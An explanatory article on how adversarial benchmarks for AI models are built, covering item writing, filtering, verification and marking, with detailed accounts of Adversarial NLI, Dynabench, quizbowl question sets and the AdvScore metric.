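# Building adversarial tests for AI models with people and models together

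## How an adversarial test item is made

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. An item is one question or task together with its answer key, the answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. In an adversarial benchmark, the makers choose items because current models fail them. People and models usually build these tests together. Either people write the questions and the makers drop those a model can answer, or a model drafts the questions and people check them.

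### Saturation and shortcuts

Ordinary benchmarks become saturated, meaning that all strong models solve nearly all the items and their scores no longer show which model is better. The researchers who released GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, in 2018 judged that the methods of the day could not solve it. Models did so in less than a year, as Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues recount in *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform for writing test items against live models.

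*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures a benchmark's saturation with an index between 0 and 1. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The paper sets the standard error of a single score s on a test of n items at √(s(1 − s)/√n), using √n instead of the usual n so that very large tests do not dominate. On a test of 10,000 items where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, R is about 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high. If the fifth-best model scored 80%, the index would fall to 0.02.

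Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above. That count depends heavily on the choice of √n. With plain n, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although their order hardly changes. Saturation is not always bad, since on a sound test it can mean that models have mastered the task. Where it hides real differences, Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular refreshes and adversarial collection. Their case for adversarial collection is the weakest of the three, because it rests on a few examples and not on their statistical model.

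Adversarial tests also become outdated. MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam were both made using models to throw out easy questions, but Artificial Analysis, an organisation that ranks models, now lists them as "legacy" evaluations on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

A benchmark can also mislead long before it saturates, because models often score well by using patterns that hold only in one dataset. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers for offensive messages, and 18.2% of the messages contained words from a list of obscenities. When workers had to get their messages past a classifier, that share fell to between 1.2% and 2.6%, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 2.8% to between 5.5% and 9.8%. A classifier that had learned little more than a list of swear words would score much higher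 on the first set than on the second.

### Five jobs and one item

Every pipeline involves five jobs: writing the item, keying it, filtering, verifying and marking. A person or a model can do each of them. Take an invented item:

*A library lends books for 14 days. Nadia borrows a book on 3 March. On 10 March she renews it for another 14 days, counted from the day of renewal. When is the book due?*

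A teacher writes this question, suspecting that models will add the second fortnight to the old due date. A writer model could also have drafted all or part of it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in which the wrong options come from the errors of 60 open-source models.

**Keying.** The teacher records 24 March as the key, the answer that counts as correct. An item needs a key before any model can fail it, because failing means giving a different answer. The item's author usually keys it, but models do this too. For one set of factual questions in the same audit, two language models labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the makers kept only the cases where the two agreed. This removes cases where only one model is wrong, but keeps those where both make the same mistake.

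**Filtering.** The makers put the question to a filter model, which wrongly answers 31 March, so the item stays. If they use several filter models (a filter panel), they need a rule for combining the results, and that rule determines what sort of test they get. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of everyday questions from Google DeepMind, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. If every model had an independent 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have a 46% chance of passing this filter. That is reasonable for a test of reliability, which is what Kelly and colleagues wanted. The five best models they tested later answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly at the first attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had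 to solve all four variants of a question in all four tries. Human reviewers also dropped any question that was hard to explain, needed expertise, or would not make a model's failure look absurd.

**Verifying.** A colleague who has not seen the answer key works out the date and also gets 24 March. In a large question-writing experiment, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had a separate group of workers check about a fifth of the questions (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*). They discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checks on it came back negative. Models now do some of this checking. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) presents EXLABEL, an AI agent that looks for coding tasks with unclear descriptions or poor tests. A model verifier can easily be too strict. In the same paper's comparison, a rival tool called SPICE rejected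 4,124 of about 5,000 tasks and had a much higher false-alarm rate than EXLABEL.

**Marking.** The evaluated model's answer to the finished item has to be compared with the key. A program can do this for a letter or a number. For free text, Kaushik and colleagues used word overlap and counted an answer as wrong if its F1 score was below 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that are in the answer. On the library item, this rule would pass the wrong answer "31 March", which scores 50% because it shares one of its two words with the key, "24 March". It could also fail a correct answer given in a long sentence. A judge model handles such cases better, and Artificial Analysis uses one to compare answers with the key on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. For tasks in a computer terminal,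 Artificial Analysis runs a test suite.

### Live writing and filtering

Models can be used while the writer is still drafting a question, or only afterwards. In live writing, the teacher types a question, sees the model's answer at once and tries again. The model correctly answers 17 March to a first version without the renewal, then gets the question wrong when the teacher adds the renewal. Dinan and colleagues gave workers two attempts for each point so that the workers could learn where the classifier was weak. The Dynabench interface also shows which words most influenced the model's prediction. The format is still in use. In November 2026 Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

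Filtering starts from a finished pool of questions, such as a thousand written by fifty teachers. The makers run one or more models on all of them and keep the questions the models get wrong. Nobody rewrites a question in response to a model, so the makers can compare the items they kept with those they dropped. That comparison is much harder after live writing, where the discarded attempts were steps towards the final item. Live writing also risks filling the test with variations on a single trick, because a writer who has found one weakness can keep using it.

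The two methods may differ less in practice than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for each question that fooled a model or with no model present. One of the models was BERT, a language model from 2018. On passages where at least one question had fooled it, BERT gave exactly the recorded answer to 32.5% of the questions written without a model. It did so for 29.6% of a random sample of the questions written to fool it and, by definition, for none of those that succeeded. Trying to fool the model made questions only slightly harder, and nearly all of the difficulty came from keeping only the questions that succeeded. But these were crowdworkers earning 15 cents per success, and experts with more time might well do better.

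### Why a model fails an item

A filter detects only that an answer differs from the key. In the library item, a model that answers 31 March has made a real mistake on a question that is harder than it looks. But if the item were slightly different, a model could fail for other reasons. If the teacher had written down 31 March as the key by mistake, a model that correctly answered 24 March would fail. Without the words "counted from the day of renewal", the question would be ambiguous, and a failing model might have taken the other reading. The failure could also be specific to one model, which might lose count when the dates are spelled out in words, while other models of similar strength do not.

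Guo (2026) argues in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the images models persistently fail in image benchmarks are a mixture of hard and mislabelled ones, because a classifier is scored as wrong whenever the label is wrong. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 50 with a wrong key, and the test keeps only the items where a filter model's answer doesn't match the key. The model solves 90% of the 950 sound items, which leaves 95, and disagrees with the wrong key on 45 of the other 50. The finished test then has 140 items, and almost a third of them have a wrong key, up from 5% in the pool. A better filter model makes this worse, because it removes more of the sound items.

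Human checkers can catch wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording, but not an item that exploits a model's quirk, because such an item looks good to a human reader. The makers need other models to catch it. Kiela and colleagues suggest putting several models of different design in the loop, but concede that this gives no guarantee about models that do not exist yet.

### Two forms of circularity

A test becomes circular when a model helps to make it and then takes it. A writer model may gain, because it may write only questions it can answer, and where its answer key is wrong, it is likely to repeat the error on the test and get credit for it. This advantage is called self-bias, a term that also covers a judge model favouring its own answers. A filter model loses, because the makers keep items that it failed. Suppose two models each solve 600 of 1,000 questions and their errors are unrelated.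 If the makers keep the 400 questions that model A fails, A scores zero and B scores about 60%. If B were the filter instead, the ranking would be reversed. The score a model loses because its own failures helped to choose the items is called its own-vote penalty. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) classes scoring models on items that their own outputs selected as a form of "circular analysis". Self-bias and the own-vote penalty can also affect related models, such as those trained from the same base.

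### From contests to crowds

One of the earliest projects, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), paid crowdworkers up to 50 cents for each web page that a hate-speech classifier misjudged. Trusted human judges supplied the correct labels. Some workers submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong. A bonus for classifier errors rewards a false label as much as a hard case if the judges miss it. The designers split the task by type of error, which let them reject such submissions quickly, and paid most for errors the classifier had made with confidence. The classifier had misjudged 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of those found by the usual sampling of its output.

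A year later Zweig and Burges (2012), in *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling*, built a public benchmark with a model's help. They took 1,040 sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories and removed one word from each. An n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it, generated thirty replacements for each missing word, and people picked four of these as wrong options. They also dropped any sentence in which the model scored the original word higher than all the alternatives. The same model scored 31% on the test, while two other n-gram models scored 36% and 39%. The models differed in other ways too, but Zweig and Burges noted that the test had "a bias against" the model used to build it.

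The idea of setting teams against each other came from a secure programming contest called "Build It Break It Fix It". *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to language. "Builders" trained systems to do tasks such as telling whether a film review is positive, and "breakers" altered sentences to make a system get one version right and the other wrong. "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as positive but could fool a system that treats "mad" as negative. The breakers supplied the correct answers themselves. Most worked by hand, but one team had a program choose the changes and used people to check grammar and labels. Turnout was small, and the question-answering task drew only one team of breakers and no outside builders.

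Crowdworkers made it possible to collect adversarial examples in larger numbers. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues used them in place of the expert breakers, retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it, and had crowdworkers attack it again, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Adversarial NLI used the same cycle on a far larger scale. By 2021, Dynabench held about 268,000 examples across four language tasks. Depending on the task, between 33% and 44% of these were model errors that other people had confirmed. An Adversarial NLI example cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for earlier, ordinary datasets, and Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool.

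## Adversarial NLI: people write until the model fails

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a short statement, called the hypothesis, relates to a passage, called the context or premise. The model labels the hypothesis as entailment if it must be true given the context, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. If the context is "The museum is closed on Mondays", then "The museum is open all week" is a contradiction and "The museum is popular" is neutral.

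In 2019 the best-known datasets for this task were SNLI and MNLI. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses without a model present, and many of the hypotheses gave away the answer. For example, workers often use "not" or "never" when writing a contradiction, and a model can learn to treat those words as a sign of contradiction. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on hypotheses alone. Without the context, it labelled about 72% of SNLI's items and 62% of MNLI's correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Nie and colleagues wanted a test that the best models of the day would fail. They had people write hypotheses that a model would mislabel, retrained the model on what the people wrote, and did this for three rounds. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has 3,200 test items and about 163,000 training examples.

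### The collection loop

A crowdworker receives a context and a target label, and must write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. The correct answer is therefore set before the crowdworker writes the hypothesis. To make the labels easier to understand, the interface words them as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.

The filter model classifies each hypothesis as soon as the worker submits it, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label. A worker who has lowered the probability of the target label from 95% to 60% knows to keep going in that direction. If the model still chooses the target label, the worker writes another hypothesis for the same context and label. Workers get up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Once the model chooses a different label, the worker explains why it may have failed, and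 the job ends.

Two other workers then verify the item. If both choose the writer's label, it counts as a confirmed failure, and if only one does, a third worker breaks the tie. If both agree on a different label, that label replaces the writer's, and the item can go only into the training set. Nie and colleagues discarded items on which the verifiers reached no agreement. They paid writers a bonus only for confirmed failures, so a worker could not earn it by mislabelling easy sentences, as some had tried in *Beat the Machine*.

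At the end of a round, Nie and colleagues set aside a development set and a test set containing only confirmed failures. The training set also included the hypotheses that the model got right, which nobody verified. They trained a new model on this training set and the older datasets, and the next group of writers tried to fool that model using new contexts.

In one item from the second round, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for fighting at close quarters, unlike ranged weapons such as bows. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model chose entailment. The worker explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat. The first two verifiers split between contradiction and neutral, and the third chose contradiction, so the item stayed in the dataset. The neutral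 label had some merit, since the passage doesn't rule out throwing a melee weapon such as an axe.

### Three rounds, and the failures that verifiers rejected

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | one BERT model | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models, retrained |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Hypotheses the model got "wrong" | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
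| Failures that verifiers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean tries per confirmed item | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per confirmed item | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The models became harder to fool. The slight rise in the failure rate in round 3 comes from the new kinds of context. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed failure rate fell again, to 6.9%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average.

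Verifiers did not confirm 38% of the apparent failures in round 1 and about half of those in rounds 2 and 3. The share grew because the models improved while the writers kept making mistakes at about the same rate. Per 100 hypotheses, confirmed failures fell from 18 in round 1 to 8 or 9 in the later rounds, while unconfirmed failures fell only from about 11 to 9. This buildup of wrong labels among the items that models fail is called label-error enrichment. Without verifiers, perhaps half of the ANLI test items from rounds 2 and 3 would have had a wrong or disputed label.

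Some of the rejected items were probably sound. A hurried verifier can miss the same detail the model missed, and two such verifiers are enough to remove a sound item. The test therefore favors inferences that most crowdworkers see quickly.

Not all the surviving items are clear-cut either. In the development and test sets, the verifiers agreed with the writer 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, about as often as in SNLI and MNLI. If these figures cover the first two verifiers, as the agreement statistics suggest, then 28% to 32% of the items needed the tie-breaker, because each such item has one dissenting vote out of two. But a linguist who reviewed 500 development items per round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

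Some keys also go out of date. One context from round 2 describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the key is entailment. Both verifiers agreed, since the year was 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, and a model that calculates their ages correctly will be marked wrong.

### Rotating models, test-only writers and balanced labels

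To stop writers from reusing a single trick, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models for each of the later rounds. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The system picked one at random for each attempt. This protects against the quirks of one training run, but the models still shared the same design and training data.

Another risk is that a model learns how particular workers write. If one worker often uses "only" to signal a contradiction, a model trained on that worker's items has an advantage on their test items. Nie and colleagues kept some workers' items out of the training data and scored models separately on those workers' test items. The results show a small effect, though the paper called the difference negligible. Before any training on ANLI, BERT scored 19.8% on the whole test and 19.9% on the items by the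 test-only writers. After training on ANLI and the older datasets, it scored 49.3% on the whole test and 44.2% on those items. RoBERTa and XLNet, another model of the period, showed gaps of 4 and 3 points. So a few points of the improvement probably came from learning the writers' habits.

The test sets contain equal numbers of the three labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33%. In the training data, 42% of the examples are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 42% on a test with that mix.

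Nie and colleagues also repeated the hypothesis-only check. A RoBERTa model trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, so the giveaways in those older datasets did not help. When they added ANLI's own hypotheses to the training data, the model reached 50%, 46% and 43% on the three rounds, still without contexts. With contexts, it scored 74%, 49% and 44%. Nie and colleagues read the narrow gap in rounds 2 and 3 as a sign of how hard the items are. It also means that most of RoBERTa's score on those rounds may have come from new giveaways in the wording.

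### Why the filter models score below chance

The BERT model that filtered round 1 scores exactly zero on the round 1 test, which contains only items that it got wrong.

In rounds 2 and 3 the writer had to fool only whichever RoBERTa model the system had picked, and the others might have answered correctly. The filter models' scores are therefore above zero, at 19.3% and 20.4%, but well below the 33% that guessing would give. A model can do worse than guessing because the writers looked for sentences that pointed it towards a wrong label. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of this class of model, and not of one model only. Their scores for other models support this:

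| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | **0.0** | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT: the same + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT: the same + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa: the same + FEVER + round 1 | 68.7 | **19.3** | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same + FEVER + rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | **20.4** |
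| BERT: everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet: everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa: everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent on each round's test set, from Nie and colleagues. Bold marks the filter model for that round. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI.*

RoBERTa beats BERT by more than four points on MNLI, which neither model helped to filter. But on round 2, the RoBERTa model used as the filter scores 13 points below the BERT model that had also trained on round 1. This own-vote penalty is large enough to put the weaker model ahead.

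The penalty also applies to models related to the filter model. On round 3, the three RoBERTa versions in the table that had not yet trained on that round score between 20% and 22%, although only one of them was the filter. The corresponding BERT versions score between 29% and 33%. Training on all three rounds narrows the differences but does not remove them. RoBERTa is then 6 points ahead of XLNet on round 1, which BERT filtered, and 2 and 4 points behind it on the two rounds that RoBERTa filtered. A later reanalysis by Phang and colleagues examined how such filtering affects rankings.

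### Dynabench and the people who wrote for it

Nie and colleagues noted that if models saturated ANLI, someone could always collect another round. Dynabench made this process permanent by letting anyone write items through a web page against the current best models. Kiela and colleagues used it to begin a fourth NLI round, this time with two filter models of different designs. They also proposed using the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of progress.

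The rate at which writers fool the model depends on many things besides the model, including the contexts, the pay, the interface and the writers' skill. Kiela and colleagues report a rate of 33% for inference, alongside a total of 170,294 examples. About 169,000 of those examples must come from ANLI's three rounds, where the rate was 9.5%, so the 33% probably describes only the new round. Either way, the higher figure doesn't show that models had become three times easier to fool.

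A changing benchmark also makes it hard to compare new models with old ones. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation researchers already accept that scores from different years' contests are not comparable. They suggested testing every model on all rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, because fixing a model's latest weakness can bring back an old one. In their sentiment task, workers who edited a real review to fool the model produced more varied sentences than workers who started from scratch. Later inference datasets such as WANLI went further by having a model draft the items and people edit them.

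MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, later formed a working group to develop Dynabench. It is unclear whether the platform still collects items in 2026. Its fourth NLI round has not replaced the original three, which researchers still used as the ANLI test in November 2026.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), three linguists and language-technology specialists, describe in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* how they wrote questions for Dynabench in a contest that year. They had to write 100 questions about short passages, with answers that the model could copy from the text. The platform counted 45 of the questions as having fooled the model. By the writers' own count, it missed another 10, nearly a fifth of the real failures, because it accepted any answer with enough words in common with the key. For a question about what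 a film producer was working on, the key was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". That is the wrong film, but the overlap score is above 70%, and an answer needed only 40% to pass.

The writers learned to exploit the model's preference for short answers by, for example, asking for the "full location" of a story. A question like that tests how much of a phrase the model copies and hardly tests reading comprehension. The writers admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural. A writer working alone took nearly 26 minutes per successful question, and a pair took 46 minutes of combined time. ANLI's crowdworkers had needed 3 to 6 minutes per confirmed item in 2019. The tasks differ and three writers are a tiny sample, but 1,000 such questions would be expensive at professional rates.

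### Experiments with and without a model

Two controlled studies tested whether people produce better data when they write examples to make a model fail than when they write ordinary examples. Both measured data quality by training models on the examples, so their main results are about training sets, but some of their other findings apply directly to tests.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI writing, compared with ANLI's three. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not entailed. One group of workers wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote against a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label,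 and the researchers kept it if all three agreed or, after two more votes, if four out of five did.

The researchers then trained a model on each group's data and tested it on about 1,000 items that NLI researchers had written without a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave the best results, and the model trained on it made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the ordinary data. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The advantage did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside NLI datasets, all three models did about equally well, and no better than before the extra training.

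Kaushik and colleagues got worse results on outside datasets in a randomised study of question writing, which covered 10,000 passages but only one round. They trained some models on questions that had fooled BERT and others on ordinary questions about the same passages. RoBERTa did 6 to 9 points better on earlier adversarial tests when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT. On 12 outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. The exceptions included DROP, whose makers had themselves used a model to reject easy questions.

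Adversarial items can still be fair test items even if they make poor training data, just as trick questions may catch students who have not understood a subject without being a good way to teach it. Neither study checked whether an adversarial test ranks models more accurately than an ordinary one, or better predicts how they will perform in use. Checking this would require building both kinds of test from the same passages, running many models on both, and comparing the rankings with performance on an independent task.

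The two studies do show how a model in the loop changes the test items. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, verification removed 30% of the hypotheses written with no model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one. So people write doubtful items only slightly more often when they are trying to fool a model. ANLI had a much higher rejection rate even though its rule was more lenient, and this must come mostly from checking only the items the model failed.

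Wallace and colleagues' data also help show whether writers repeat a single trick. Hypotheses written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written with no model, and those written against the updated model were the least alike. The differences are small, but they support retraining the filter model between rounds. The sentences became more complex from round to round only when the model was updated. Both adversarial groups left fewer clues to the correct label than the group writing with no model. A model given only the hypotheses got 69% to 70% right on the adversarial data and 75% on the data written with no model.

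Kaushik and colleagues found that the mix of questions shifts towards those the filter model answers badly. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". Of the same number written by workers trying to fool BERT, 103 did, and among the questions that succeeded, the figure was 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so the workers asked about them less and the filter removed many of the date questions they did ask. A score on the successful questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles dates, or how it would do on the questions people normally ask.

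Wallace and colleagues' expert-written test shows that a hard test does not always need a filter. It left a gap of nearly nine points between the best model and people, and because no model was used to choose the items, none lost points for that reason. But those were 2021 models, and experts would find it much harder to write such a test today without trying their questions on a model first.

### Where current models stand

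Developers largely stopped reporting ANLI scores before models had mastered the test. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3's was the only major announcement of a large language model to include an NLI score. They tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none scored above 70% on ANLI's third round.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the most recent scores, with accuracy averaged over the three rounds. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, got 77.9% on a subset of 400 items. Among the models that answered directly, Qwen3.8-27B got 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. Nie and colleagues' 2019 RoBERTa model, which was trained on ANLI, got 56.1% in the same comparison. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test the current models from Anthropic, Google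 or OpenAI, which may well do better.

The order of difficulty has held up. OLMo 3 32B, an open model released years after ANLI, scored 74% on round 1, 61% on round 2 and 57% on round 3, after correcting for its bias toward certain answers. This suggests that the later rounds do more than exploit oddities of RoBERTa, since a model from a different line also scores much lower on them. ANLI items also depend less on giveaways than MNLI items do. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. They also found no signs that memorisation explains the results. Most of the Wikipedia passages from rounds 1 and 2 appear in the public training data they searched, but the hypotheses rarely do.

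How far scores can rise above 78% depends on how reliable the answer keys are. ANLI's verifiers agreed with the writers about 85% of the time, but these items had been kept because verifiers agreed with the writers, so a new crowdworker would probably score lower. A careful expert could score much higher if the linguist was right that only 3% to 4% of the items are doubtful. Madaan and colleagues checked 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama model had been marked wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. A similar check of the ANLI items that today's best models fail would show how many of those failures are real errors.

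## Quizbowl and AdvQA: checking that people can answer what models cannot

ANLI's verifiers chose among three labels, so two of them could agree on a wrong one by chance. Open-ended questions allow a stricter check, in which people answer without seeing the answer key and the test makers compare their accuracy with the models'. If skilled people give the answer in the key and models don't, the key is probably right and the wording clear, and the models are probably at fault.

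### Trivia writers who could see the model's clues

Quizbowl is a quiz game for school and university teams. A moderator reads a question several sentences long that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and the first player to recognise the answer presses a buzzer to interrupt. Ordinary questions are often easy for computers, because a single rare word can give the answer away. In past questions "martensite" appeared only where the answer was steel, so a program could answer without knowing anything else about steel.

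For *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited quizbowl enthusiasts to write questions that would fool a computer but not a person. A writer first picks the correct answer and then types clues. The interface lists the model's five best guesses, marks the point where the model first gets the answer right, and highlights the words that most influenced the guess. For a neural network, a word's highlight approximates how much the prediction would change if that word were removed.

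In the paper's example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The writer's first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model immediately answers correctly because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the model changes its answer to Chopin. When the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" gives the answer away again, the writer translates it into German. Neither change makes the question much harder for someone who knows Brahms's music.

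115 people wrote 1,213 questions, two-thirds of them against a search-based system and the rest against a neural network. Writers could submit questions that did not fool the model, so this set is less strictly filtered than ANLI.

To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary questions from a national high school championship. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 42% of the question still unread, compared with 28% for the ordinary ones. The check covered only 5% of the dataset, but human teams later played more than 400 questions in live matches.

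The models did much worse. A third model, which no writer had seen, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions and 32.4% of those written against the search system. Studio Ousia, the best quizbowl program of the time, had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on the adversarial ones.

Questions written to defeat the search system also defeated the neural networks, but those written to defeat the neural network had little effect on the search system. Writers beat the search system mainly by removing names and familiar phrases, which all the models relied on. The neural network was more easily thrown off by added clues. On a question about Tiananmen Square, it recognised a clue about the *World Economic Herald* until the writer added one about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders with less and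 less facial hair. People could still answer the question, so it was fair, but a human check cannot detect that it mostly exposed a quirk of one model.

### Skill, difficulty and discriminability

Comparing the percentages of people and models who answer a question correctly does not distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones. "What is a capital of Georgia?" and "Who founded Tbilisi?" might both have a success rate of 50%, the first because it is ambiguous and the second because it is hard. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two cases by looking at who gets each question right. If mostly strong respondents do, the question is hard but sound. If strong and weak respondents do equally well, success depends on something other than skill, such as whether they think of the state or the country.

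Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use the version of the theory with two parameters per question. Each respondent, whether a person or a model, has a skill β. Each question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, which sets how strongly success depends on skill. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

A respondent whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If γ is 2, a respondent one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a respondent one unit below it has a 12% chance. If γ is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. If γ is 0, everyone has a 50% chance.

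A program estimates all the skills, difficulties and discriminabilities from a table of right and wrong answers, adjusting them together until they make the table as probable as possible. The scale has no natural zero, so Sung and colleagues assume that skills centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

### From the three quantities to AdvScore

Sung and colleagues use the fitted numbers to compute AdvScore, which measures how adversarial a question is. AdvScore starts with the margin, μ, which is the gap between skilled people and skilled models. To calculate it, they average the skills of the people who are above average among people, then use the formula to find how likely someone with that average skill is to answer correctly. They do the same for the models that are above average among models, and subtract the models' probability from the people's. A margin of 0.17 means that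 a skilled person is 17 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than a skilled model.

Dividing the margin by 1 + δ then discounts it for disagreement among experts. The experts are people at least one standard deviation above the human average. The formula gives each expert a probability of answering correctly, and δ is the average distance of these probabilities from their mean.

The last step adds a bonus for discriminability. A question gives γ²p(1 − p) units of statistical information about a respondent, which is greatest when the respondent has a 50% chance. Added up over all possible skills, this comes to exactly γ, because γp(1 − p) is the slope of p. Sung and colleagues convert the total to a number between 0 and 1, κ = 1 − e^(−γ), and multiply by 1 + κ. The full score is

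AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

They used it to compare four datasets. AdvQA is their own set of trivia questions, and TrickMe is the set by Wallace and colleagues. FM2 contains factual claims to judge as true or false. Bamboogle contains questions that take two facts to answer, such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

| Dataset | Margin μ | Expert disagreement δ | Discriminability κ | AdvScore |
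|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

*Averages over each dataset's questions, from Sung and colleagues.*

For AdvQA, dividing 0.17 by 1.08 gives 0.157, and multiplying that by 1.93 gives 0.304. The published 0.31 is slightly higher because the table's figures are rounded and a dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores. FM2 and Bamboogle have negative scores because the skilled models did better than the skilled people. Bamboogle separates strong from weak respondents as well as AdvQA does, but multiplying by that separation factor nearly doubles a negative margin.

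The discount has little effect. Even Bamboogle's δ of 0.11 shrinks the margin by only a tenth. The discount also doesn't detect ambiguity in the way Sung and colleagues intend. On the Georgia question, γ is near zero, so every expert has about a 50% chance of answering correctly and δ is also near zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because its margin is near zero. The discount is largest for a highly discriminating question whose difficulty falls in the middle of the experts' range of skill, and such a question may be sound.

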